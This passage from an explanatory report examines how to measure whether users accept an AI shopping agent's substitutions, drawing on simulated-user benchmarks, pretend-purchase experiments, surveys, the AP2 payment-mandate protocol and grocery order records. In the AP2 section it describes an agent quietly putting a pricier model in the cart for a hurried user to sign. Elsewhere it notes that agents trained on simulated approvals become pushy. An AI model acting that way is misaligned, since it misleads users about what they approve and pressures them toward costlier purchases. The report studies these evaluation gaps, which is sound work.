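where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For GPT-4o's polite expressions, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. For its very short messages, it gives about 7.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0. Comparing the three groups of human participants with one another gave an index of 92.7.

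| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing of information (D2) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings (Eval) | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

More than 40% of the total gap comes from communication style. A developer could raise a simulator's index by making it write "please" less often, without making its decisions more realistic. None of the six components separately measures whether the customer accepts a substitute, so a simulator could score well and still be wrong about the $620 television.

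### When people and graders disagree

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used the survey to compare the grader's verdicts with the participants' own. Of the runs that the grader failed, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of the runs it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so participants reported success about as often when the grader failed the agent as when it passed it.

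Some of this disagreement may come from definitions. The survey had a separate answer for runs in which the agent could not complete the task because of a policy and explained why, and the grader passed 81% of those runs. If the 33% includes such refusals, the real disagreement is smaller.

Both the grader and the participants can misjudge whether the agent succeeded. The grader can fail an acceptable solution that differs from the expected one, and a later audit found faults in the tasks and grading of this version of τ-bench. Participants could judge only by what appeared on the screen, so when they exchanged a keyboard, they could not check on delivery, as a real customer could, whether it was the right one.

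Using GPT-5.1 as the grader did not reproduce people's ratings. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, and gave more favourable answers about using it again, but it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as complete.

A similar gap appears in software development, where a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, uses automated tests to check whether an agent's code resolves an issue. For a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

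Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. On average, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader.

That figure already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval counted as half the human level. Since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that the projects had already accepted, a single maintainer's decision is a noisy measure of whether a change is acceptable, and a single shopper's decision is probably noisy too.

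METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt each and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The maintainers knew the projects well, which makes them better judges than people playing a customer, but their decisions were also hypothetical because nobody was going to merge the code.

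### How the error varies with the task and the user

Seshadri and colleagues first varied the model that simulated the customer while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

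They then selected 18 shop tasks for people to attempt. They graded the difficulty of each candidate task by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks from each of the six levels, from no successes to five. Each participant attempted four tasks with the same agent.

The calibration error compares success rates level by level:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|

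Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. At the hardest level, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with the simulator and 30.8% of the time with Americans. At the fourth level, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with Americans. If the two levels have equal weight, the error is

0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 percentage points

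Averaging the success rates would hide most of this, because the errors run in opposite directions. Over the two levels, the simulator averages 30% and humans average 34.9%, a difference of only 4.9 points. Across all six levels, the calibration error for American participants was 15.1 points.

It was larger for some users than for others. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

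| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

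The gap in success between the two American groups was 8 points among people under 35 and almost 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of race, and the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

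A single simulator cannot match two groups whose success rates differ this much. If a developer tunes it to behave like the first group, the success rate it produces will be too high for the second.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, and 40.0% of those with the simulator. People misunderstood the instructions or carried out only part of them. Some of these mistakes may come from the study itself, because participants had to learn from a page of text what real customers already know about their own orders.

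### Why the two studies differ on the direction of error

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators make agents look too successful. Seshadri and colleagues find this on moderately difficult tasks but the reverse on the hardest ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted their tasks.

Their hardest level consisted of tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with the simulator. The agent's success rate with people could not be lower than 0%, so any difference had to make the simulator look pessimistic. Some tasks would have been in that level through bad luck, since an agent that normally completes a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five runs in a row (0.7⁵). Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted tasks by the average result across all their simulators, which makes the sorting much less sensitive to luck.

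Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fourth level. If chance alone had placed tasks at 60%, their success rate in new runs should move towards the benchmark's average, which was about 68% with this agent and simulator. With Americans, the agent's success rate was only 39.0%. The simulator therefore seems to overstate the agent's success on those tasks, although there were only three of them.

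The two studies agree on overall averages. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% of the time with Americans. The remaining differences may come from the agents, since GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4o, or from the tasks, since one study used all 165 and the other used a set with an even spread of difficulty.

### Attempts to repair a simulator by prompting

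If simulators are too polite and forthcoming, a developer might tell them to behave differently. In a prompt based on their own findings, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
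|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (0 to 1) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt brought the simulator's politeness and information sharing closer to human levels. But the simulator became far too uncertain and expressed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The agent's success rates also moved further from its success rates with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude from this small experiment only that correcting one behaviour can distort another, not that prompting can never work.

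Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling the simulator to use polite expressions only once or twice in a conversation. This moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenyan participants increased it by 8.6 points.

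### Language models as stand-in shoppers

A simulator could be right about customers in general but wrong about each individual. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each completed two tasks, such as choosing a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution. The researchers described each person's background, personality and shopping habits to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted the same tasks in that person's role.

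The models' decisions on whether to buy matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall). But all the participants found something to buy, so a model that bought every time would have matched them perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether a model would decline to buy when a person would.

The model and the person chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Some of this disagreement is to be expected in a shop with so many similar monitors, and nobody checked whether the same people would choose the same product twice. Still, such low agreement makes the model a doubtful guide to which television a person would accept in place of a sold-out one.

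The models also clicked on more recommended products per session than people did (1.9 compared with 1.2) and asked more follow-up questions. Their comments on Rufus were almost all positive, while people complained about seeing clothes for the wrong gender and having fewer options than in an ordinary search. Yet people were more satisfied than the models with the product they had chosen. The tasks ended when the product was in the cart, so none of the participants spent any money.

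*CustomerSim* (2026) reports that models playing retail customers frequently accepted recommendations that violated their stated preferences or dealbreakers. For example, a simulated customer with a firm $600 limit might well agree to buy a $620 television. With extra training, a model refused unsuitable products more consistently and left when the shop had nothing suitable, but it remained somewhat lenient.

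### Customers who can walk away

Participants in both τ-bench studies were playing a role and had nothing to lose, so their answers may show hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do when the choice is real. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, adds that such studies tell participants what to want. A participant told to exchange a keyboard, for example, cannot decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

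Chen compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and parents looking for partners for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a Claude model write the parent's next message from the conversation so far and a profile of the parent. Chen also used a language model to rate the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

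The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps closer to a purchase than the real ones for parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 steps closer for those who never did. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the parent's real message was "Busy", while the simulated message was a question about how much the service cost.

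Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The error for parents who never paid fell to 0.10 steps, but the simulator now placed those who did pay 0.19 steps further from buying than they were. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too harsh, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to pay and the other is about to leave. A simulator that sees only the conversation and similar profiles has to treat them alike, so it will seem too keen compared with the parent who leaves and too reluctant compared with the one who pays. If the two errors are weighted to reflect that 28% of parents in the full dataset paid, the instruction reduced the average error from about 0.31 steps to 0.02.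 The instruction may therefore have worked well for estimating how customers behave overall, though it would not let a developer predict what a particular customer would do.

Chen also found that, with the standard prompt, the simulator's error depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real messages and 4.7% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. A shopping agent that talks up the $620 television would similarly persuade more simulated customers than real ones, and a developer who trains the agent on simulated approvals would teach it to be pushy.

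Chen's study covers one unusual service, where parents often refuse indirectly out of politeness. Language models assigned the labels and no people checked them, although a model from another company produced similar results.

### When a simulator is good enough

Despite these errors, simulators are cheaper than people and easier to reuse. In 2024, having GPT-4 play the customer cost $0.23 per τ-bench task. Sun and colleagues paid participants $15.50 an hour, and Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes. At that pay and pace, one human conversation costs about $2.40, before recruitment and quality checks. A simulator can also play the same customer again for every new version of an agent, while a person remembers the last attempt.

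Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using both simulated users and people. A developer can use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Sun and colleagues similarly see simulated shoppers as useful for early tests, with people confirming the results.

A biased simulator can still rank agents correctly if it favours all of them by about the same amount. Chen's result for sales pitches shows how the ranking can go wrong. If one agent pitches the more expensive television and another neutrally asks whether the customer wants it, the simulator gives the first agent an unfair advantage.

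Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing checks could detect faults in simulated users. They planted ten faults in simulated users of agents that build things such as websites and games. One made the simulated user approve broken work, and another made it favour a particular agent.

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten failures. Three other sets of checks each detected five or six, but all missed the favouritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks detected all ten, but they had designed them with these failures in mind. None of the six simulators they tested with these checks did best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users as a group, and staying true to the individual user.

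Their checks are also less reliable when a fault affects only some conversations. Their measure of group behaviour perfectly separated a faulty group of simulated users from a sound one when every user in the faulty group approved broken work, but it did no better than chance when half of them did.

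## Pretend purchases and surveys: what people say they would accept

A developer can ask people, rather than a language model, whether they would accept a substitute in a pretend purchase that costs them nothing. These shoppers can follow their own tastes, unlike the people who played customers in τ-bench, who had instructions about what to want.

The experiments closest to the sold-out television example come from online grocery shopping, where an item often sells out after the customer has checked out and the shop picks a replacement. *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock* (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022) reports that 30% to 45% of shoppers are dissatisfied with their replacement, and tests which replacements people would accept.

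### A pretend grocery order

The experiments involved 3,405 UK shoppers in two waves. The first covered cereals and margarine, and the second covered frozen pizza, crisps and ketchup. Shoppers first marked which products they had bought in the past 12 months. They then shopped in one category from an online shelf with pictures and a large grocer's real prices, chose a delivery time and checked out without paying. Next, they had to imagine being told that their item was out of stock and being offered a substitute, shown with its picture and price, which they could accept or reject.

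The software randomly offered one of three types of substitute: the same brand in another flavour, the same flavour from another well-known brand, or the same flavour from the supermarket's own label. This let Hoang and Breugelmans test two rules for choosing substitutes. One is to match the "dominant attribute", the feature that matters most in that category, and the other is to offer something the customer has bought before.

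They expected the most important attribute to vary by category. Margarine and ketchup come in few varieties, and their brands range from standard to premium, so brand should matter most. Cereals, pizza and crisps come in many flavours and no brand is best for everyone, so flavour should matter most. The results matched these predictions in all five categories.

| Share who accepted | Same brand, other flavour | Same flavour, other brand | Bought before | Not bought before |
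|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 21% | 41% | 62% | 29% |
| Pizza | 63% | 79% | 88% | 64% |
| Crisps | 35% | 65% | 81% | 49% |
| Margarine | 65% | 56% | 84% | 50% |
| Ketchup | 71% | 55% | 84% | 56% |

The evidence on past purchases is a little weaker than that on brand and flavour, because the software did not assign past purchases at random. Hoang and Breugelmans checked afterwards whether each shopper had bought the substitute before. Someone who buys ten kinds of cereal is more likely to have bought any given one, and may also be less fussy. The effect of past purchases remained after they controlled for the number of products each shopper had bought, but popular products could still be both more widely bought and easier to accept.

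Their recommended rule combines past purchases with attribute matching. For margarine and ketchup, the shop should offer a past purchase that shares either the brand or the flavour of the missing item. For cereals, pizza and crisps, it should offer a past purchase only if the flavour matches or if both products are own-label. If no past purchase qualifies, the shop should offer a product that matches the missing item's dominant attribute.

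Among shoppers with a usable past purchase, acceptance was 66% when the shop picked one of their past purchases at random and 75% under the recommended rule. Hoang and Breugelmans do not mention testing the rule on new shoppers. If they used the same shoppers to devise and test it, the gain may be smaller with new ones. They warn against relying on the absolute rates because the purchases were hypothetical.

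An agent with access to a customer's grocery orders could apply this rule. The rule would help less with televisions, which people buy too rarely to have a useful history. The experiments also don't show whether brand, screen size or something else is the dominant attribute of a television, though experiments with the same design could test this.

### Shoppers who ignored the price

The price of the substitute had no significant effect in either wave. Hoang and Breugelmans suggest this may be because the shoppers had no money at stake.

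Their statistical model shows how small the effect was. It gives the probability of acceptance as

P(accept) = e^U / (1 + e^U)

where U is a score that adds up the features of the substitute and the shopper. For a margarine substitute of the same brand, with the other variables set to zero, U is 0.44 and the probability is 61%. For one that matches on flavour instead, U falls by 0.73 and the probability is 43%.

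In the first wave, each extra pound on the price raised U by 0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.23. Even at the bottom of that interval, an extra pound would lower acceptance only from 50% to about 48%. The second wave gave almost the same limit. For crisps alone, shoppers were significantly more likely to accept a substitute that cost more.

People probably care more about price when they are paying for their own groceries, so an experiment of this kind would be a poor way to find out whether users would accept a $620 television in place of a $580 one.

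### How far stated and real choices differ

Most research on hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real choices, concerns willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for something. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define the bias as a ratio:

hypothetical bias = stated willingness to pay ÷ real willingness to pay

To measure real willingness to pay, researchers have to make people's answers binding. In one method, a participant names a maximum price and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the maximum, the participant must buy the product at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale. Participants do best to answer honestly, because they may have to overpay if they name too high a maximum and may miss a bargain if they name one that is too low.

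Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies containing 115 comparisons between stated and real figures. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%.

A developer can't correct an acceptance rate by taking 21% off it, because the bias is in the prices people state. Suppose every user overstates by exactly 21%. A user who says they would pay up to $750 for a television would really pay about $620. Anyone whose stated maximum is between $620 and $750 would accept a $620 television in a survey but refuse it at a real checkout. The survey's acceptance rate will be nearly right if few users are in that range, and far too high if most are.

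Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that the bias was larger for more expensive products, perhaps because budgets limit only real spending. It was larger too for specialty goods, which people take the most trouble to choose, and in studies that asked the same people for both real and hypothetical figures instead of comparing separate groups.

The bias also depends on how researchers ask. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it was about 10 percentage points larger with indirect methods than with direct questions such as "What is the most you would pay?" In indirect methods, people choose among products with different features and prices, and researchers infer willingness to pay from those choices. Many researchers distrust direct questions and prefer indirect methods, but a realistic shopping task does not guarantee realistic answers about money.

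Estimates from other fields are higher. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of 1.35 in 28 studies, which Schmidt and Bijmolt describe as focused on public goods. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, reports that stated figures averaged 3.2 times the real ones. Some of the gap between the two may come from comparing a median with a mean, because a few very large ratios can pull a mean far above the median. Murphy and colleagues' ratios were strongly skewed upward.

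A correction learned from crisps would probably be too small for televisions, which cost far more, and one learned from willingness to pay may not suit substitutions at all. People who refuse to buy a product in a pricing study keep their money, but a real grocery customer who rejects a substitute may have no cereal for breakfast. Pretend shoppers don't face that inconvenience, so they may reject substitutes they would accept in real life. They may also accept substitutes they would resent paying for. Without records of real orders, it isn't clear which error is larger.

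### Surveys on letting AI buy

Surveys about AI shopping mostly ask how much control people would give up. One of the best documented is about financial products. In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with everyday bank accounts for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* includes the full wording of its service descriptions.

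Each respondent considered three versions of one of five services, such as managing insurance. In the first, the AI reviews the customer's policies and makes suggestions. In the second, it can renew or switch a policy but needs permission each time. In the third, it acts alone in situations the customer has specified in advance and reports what it has done.

| Would definitely or probably use it | AI suggests | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone on preset instructions |
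|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five services | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The second and third versions correspond to two senses of acceptance, approving an action when asked and authorising it in advance. Respondents clearly preferred to be asked. Some of the decline may come from the order of the questions, because everyone saw the versions with the least autonomy first. The task also mattered, since as many people would let an AI manage their insurance alone as would let one only suggest moving money between their accounts.

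Surveys about shopping give very different answers. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported the Croud Consumer Index. Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, used surveys by Ipsos, a market research company that sells brands advice on AI shopping. Gartner (2026), a business research company, published its own survey. YouGov (2026) ran one survey for an online talk show recorded at an AI conference and designed another with a director at Visa, which sells services for shopping by AI agents.

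| What people would let AI do | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buy something without approval for that purchase (ConsumerAffairs) | Over 2,000 US consumers | 69% |
| Make purchases for them (YouGov, with Visa) | 1,000 Americans | 42% |
| Purchase items automatically (Wilson) | 7,954 people aware of AI tools, in 15 countries | 33% |
| Spend any amount without final approval (YouGov, talk show) | 1,000 Americans | 20% at most |
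| Make the purchase decision (Gartner) | 322 US consumers | 11% at most, depending on the product |

The wording of the questions explains some of this range, which is too wide for sampling error to explain (about three percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000). The talk-show survey asked, "how much would you be comfortable with it spending without your final approval?" 56% would not let AI shop for them at all, and 24% wanted to approve every purchase. The survey with Visa asked how likely people were to let AI make purchases for them. Someone who expected to approve each purchase could answer "likely", and that survey's 42% is close to the 44% in the talk-show survey who did not rule out AI shopping.

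The 69% figure is harder to reconcile with the other results. It counts anyone who would let AI buy at least one thing without asking, but the talk-show question also allowed for very small purchases.

Adding a condition can change the answer considerably within one survey. In Wilson's, 33% of respondents already let AI buy items automatically or would consider it, but the figure was 54% when the AI would watch prices and buy when they dropped. It was 60% for finding alternatives to out-of-stock items, though that doesn't necessarily include buying them.

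The amount of money also matters. In a separate Ipsos poll, 557 Americans said they would let AI buy things depending on the product or cost. Only 8% of them would let it spend $250 or more, the range that would include the television.

### Willingness to delegate and acceptance of a change

None of these surveys measures the acceptance probability, which concerns a particular change to a particular order. Someone who would never let an agent buy a television unasked may happily approve the $620 model at checkout, and the wrong cereal may annoy someone who lets an agent do the weekly shop.

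The surveys also include many people who will never use a shopping agent. The 56% who would not let AI shop for them affect how many customers an agent attracts, but as long as they stay away, they don't affect how often its customers accept a change.

An agent that follows people's general preferences may even choose the wrong substitute. Hoang and Breugelmans' cereal shoppers accepted the same flavour from another brand about twice as often as another flavour from the same brand. Yet when Ipsos asked Americans how AI should choose products for them, 29% wanted the brand they bought most often and another 16% wanted only brands they had bought before, which could lead a developer to make an agent stick to the same brand. The studies asked different questions in different countries, but the cereal experiment is the better guide to replacing cereal because its shoppers were responding to a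 named product.

### Choosing what to test with real customers

Like simulated users, pretend purchases are better at ranking options than at predicting how many people will accept them. For cereals, options that matched the flavour beat those that matched the brand by 20 percentage points, so hypothetical bias would have to differ greatly between the two to reverse the result.

The ranking is less reliable when the options differ in price. For ketchup, 59% of shoppers accepted the same flavour from another well-known brand, compared with 48% for the supermarket's own label. Own-label products are usually cheaper, and the pretend shoppers paid little attention to price. The gap could shrink or reverse when people spend real money, so it is a good hypothesis for a live test.

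Pretend purchases can also show which changes an agent should not make without asking. Only 17% of cereal shoppers accepted another flavour of the same brand if they had not bought that flavour before. Real customers may be less choosy when the alternative is no cereal, but this result is reason enough for a developer to make the agent ask first.

A developer could use a pretend shop to compare dozens of substitute televisions that differ in brand, screen size, delivery date and returns period, then offer the most promising ones to paying customers. The live test should vary the price even if the pretend shoppers ignored it.

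## Records from live systems: what users approve, refuse and do next

A live purchase, unlike a simulated one, leaves records of decisions that cost somebody money. The shop stores what the customer ordered, what it delivered, what the customer returned and when they next bought something. The agent's developer can store what the user asked for and what the agent offered. Together, these records can cover all four senses of acceptance: a limit set beforehand, a "yes" at checkout, a purchase the user keeps, and a later order.

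Agents now buy enough to produce such records in quantity. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that, according to Meta's earnings call in October, shopping was the most common use of the company's Muse agent and purchases averaged over $200. That average doesn't show how many orders changed before checkout or what users thought of the changes.

According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. A bank that sees a $620 charge in its payment records can't tell whether the user had asked for a television under $600. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to share this information.

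### A signature on an exact order

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for recording what a user has authorised. In April 2026 Google released the current version, 0.2, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

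When the user is present, a purchase follows the steps below, simplified from AP2's *Flow Examples*.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout, which fixes the item, the seller and the total price. The sample in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also includes standard shipping and 30-day returns.
2. The agent chooses a payment method and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the order and goes to the shop. The payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the user's payment details.
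3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the wallet app, shows the user what the mandates contain. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the app signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
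6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code rather than a language model, so the user sees the order itself instead of the agent's description of it.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that a program computes from its text. If anything in the checkout changes, so does the hash. If the shop raises the price of the $580 television to $620 after the user signs but before the payment starts, the mandate no longer matches the cart, so the shop has to reject it and the agent needs a new signature. The same happens if the shop cuts the returns period stated in the checkout from 30 days to 14.

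The hash does not protect against changes the agent makes before the user signs. If the $580 model sells out while the agent is shopping, the agent can put the $620 model in the cart and present that for signature. The checkout mandate has fields for the checkout, its hash, and the mandate's start and expiry times, but none for the user's original request. A user who signs in a hurry may not notice the substitution, and the record will then contain a valid approval of a $620 television with no sign of the change. To count accepted changes, a researcher would have to compare each mandate with the conversation that led to it.

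### A signature on limits

Version 0.2 also covers purchases that the agent makes while the user is away. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is the request "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of an exact order. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits, and the shop checks the order.

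AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit on the payment, including a range for the amount and a list of allowed payees. The order has only two standard limits, a list of allowed shops and a list of acceptable items. The items in the cart have to match the list in both kind and number. An order with an unrequested wall bracket would fail, as it would on the exact-cart measure in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's sandbox.

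Suppose the television user allows two shops, three models and a total of up to $600.

| Change | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Needs a new signature | Goes through if the model is on the list |
| Price rises from $580 to $590 | Needs a new signature | Goes through |
| Price rises from $580 to $620 | Needs a new signature | Fails |
| Another seller | Needs a new signature | Goes through if the seller is on the list |
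| Delivery in three weeks | Needs a new signature if the checkout states the delivery time | Goes through |
| 14-day returns instead of 30 | Needs a new signature if the checkout states the returns period | Goes through |

The user authorised the $10 rise in advance, so it needs no further consent while they are absent. The rise to $620 breaks the limit, so the credential provider can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve or refuse the exact order.

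The user asked for a 30-day returns period, which is harder to enforce because the protocol has no standard limit for delivery or terms. Developers can define new limits, but until they do, only the agent can enforce that part of the request, and developers need sandbox tests to find out how reliably it does so.

Sandbox tests can also catch errors in how developers write the limits. *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, and $200 appears as 20000 in a full sample. A shorter example in the same document has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the shorter example and wrote 600 for the television would have capped the purchase at $6.

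The shop can't check a limit like "something similar", because the list of acceptable items contains product codes. The agent has to turn the phrase into particular models, and the user has to sign for them. If the request isn't for a specific product, the shop can require the user to come back and confirm. The protocol gives no meaning to the order of the list, so the user can't rank the models. The agent also shows the shop only the entries needed to check the purchase. The shop's record will show that the user allowed the $590 model, but not that the user would have preferred either of two others.

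### What a valid signature proves

*Flow Examples* and its companion documents describe the checks at purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds further checks for disputes, after which the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That evidence could settle whether the user saw a price of $620, but it would not show whether the user compared the television with the one that had sold out, or was glad to have it.

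A purchase can satisfy every limit and still be unwanted. The user might sign an open mandate on Monday, buy a television in a local shop on Wednesday, and forget to cancel the mandate. If the agent then buys the $590 model on Friday, the user ends up with two televisions even though every signature is valid. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* advises developers to limit how long mandates last and to notify users even when the agent acts alone, which would make this less likely.

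*AP2 Mandates* (2026), the Universal Commerce Protocol's guide to using the mandates in a related shopping standard, says that the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds". A user's signature on an exact order records approval, and a signature on a set of limits records authorisation in advance. Neither measures the user's satisfaction. The protocol's receipts end with the purchase, so developers need other records to find out whether users kept what they bought or used the agent again.

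### What grocery customers did next

Supermarkets have been replacing sold-out goods for years, and they know when their customers came back. Many grocers fill online orders from ordinary shop shelves. A customer may pay hours before an employee gets to the order, according to New York University's Stern School of Business. Other shoppers can empty the shelf in the meantime.

*Navigating online order fulfillment failures* (Amorim, Eng-Larsson and Rooderkerk, 2025) studied what customers did after a large grocer failed to deliver an online order as placed. The grocer had sent a substitute, sent only part of the order, or refunded the missing goods. On average, these failures delayed the customer's next order by 7.22%, or about one day for a household that orders every two weeks.

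The delay was longer when the missing item was non-perishable, and customers cut their spending most clearly when the item had been on promotion. Substitutions recovered lost sales but often lengthened the delay. *Did you know that failures in online orders can represent revenue losses*, a summary by INESC TEC, the research institute that led the study, gives a delay of about 24 hours after a refund and almost twice that after a substitution. The data covered 65,000 orders.

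Amorim and colleagues used panel data, which follow the same customers over time. According to NAISS's *The effect of mitigation measures for order fulfillment failures in online retail* (2024), a Swedish computing service's record of the project, the researchers first estimated how failures affected later purchases, then examined how the grocer's response altered that effect.

Panel data let us compare how long a customer waits to order again after a failed order with how long the same customer waits after a complete one. This keeps people who always order rarely from distorting the result. But failures don't happen at random. A large order is more likely to include an item that sells out, and it also takes a household longer to eat, so it will tend to come before a long wait even if the customer doesn't mind the missing item. The accuracy of an estimate from these records therefore depends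 on how well it accounts for order size and anything else that affects both the failures and the waits.

Part of the extra day that customers waited after a substitution, compared with a refund, may reflect less need to shop rather than annoyance. A customer who is refunded for rice still has no rice and so has a reason to shop again soon, while a customer who receives another brand can wait. Need can't be the whole explanation, because customers also waited longer after a substitution than after a complete order, and in both cases they had rice.

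### When the sale and the next order disagree

A customer may keep substitute rice only because dinner is that evening. If the customer then waits longer than usual to order again, the delay suggests they were not satisfied with the substitution, but a shop that looks only at the sale will judge it a success.

An invented example shows how the two measures can conflict. A household spends $100 every 14 days, or about $7 a day. The shop replaces a sold-out $4 packet of rice instead of refunding it, which saves a $4 sale. If the household then places its next order a day later than it would have after a refund, and never makes up the difference, the shop loses about $7 in sales. Replacing a $60 item would still increase the shop's sales despite the same delay.

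A late online order may not be a loss for the grocer, because some customers may have bought from its physical shops instead. INESC TEC reports that frustrated shoppers move their spending to other channels or to competitors, and the two outcomes have very different consequences for the company.

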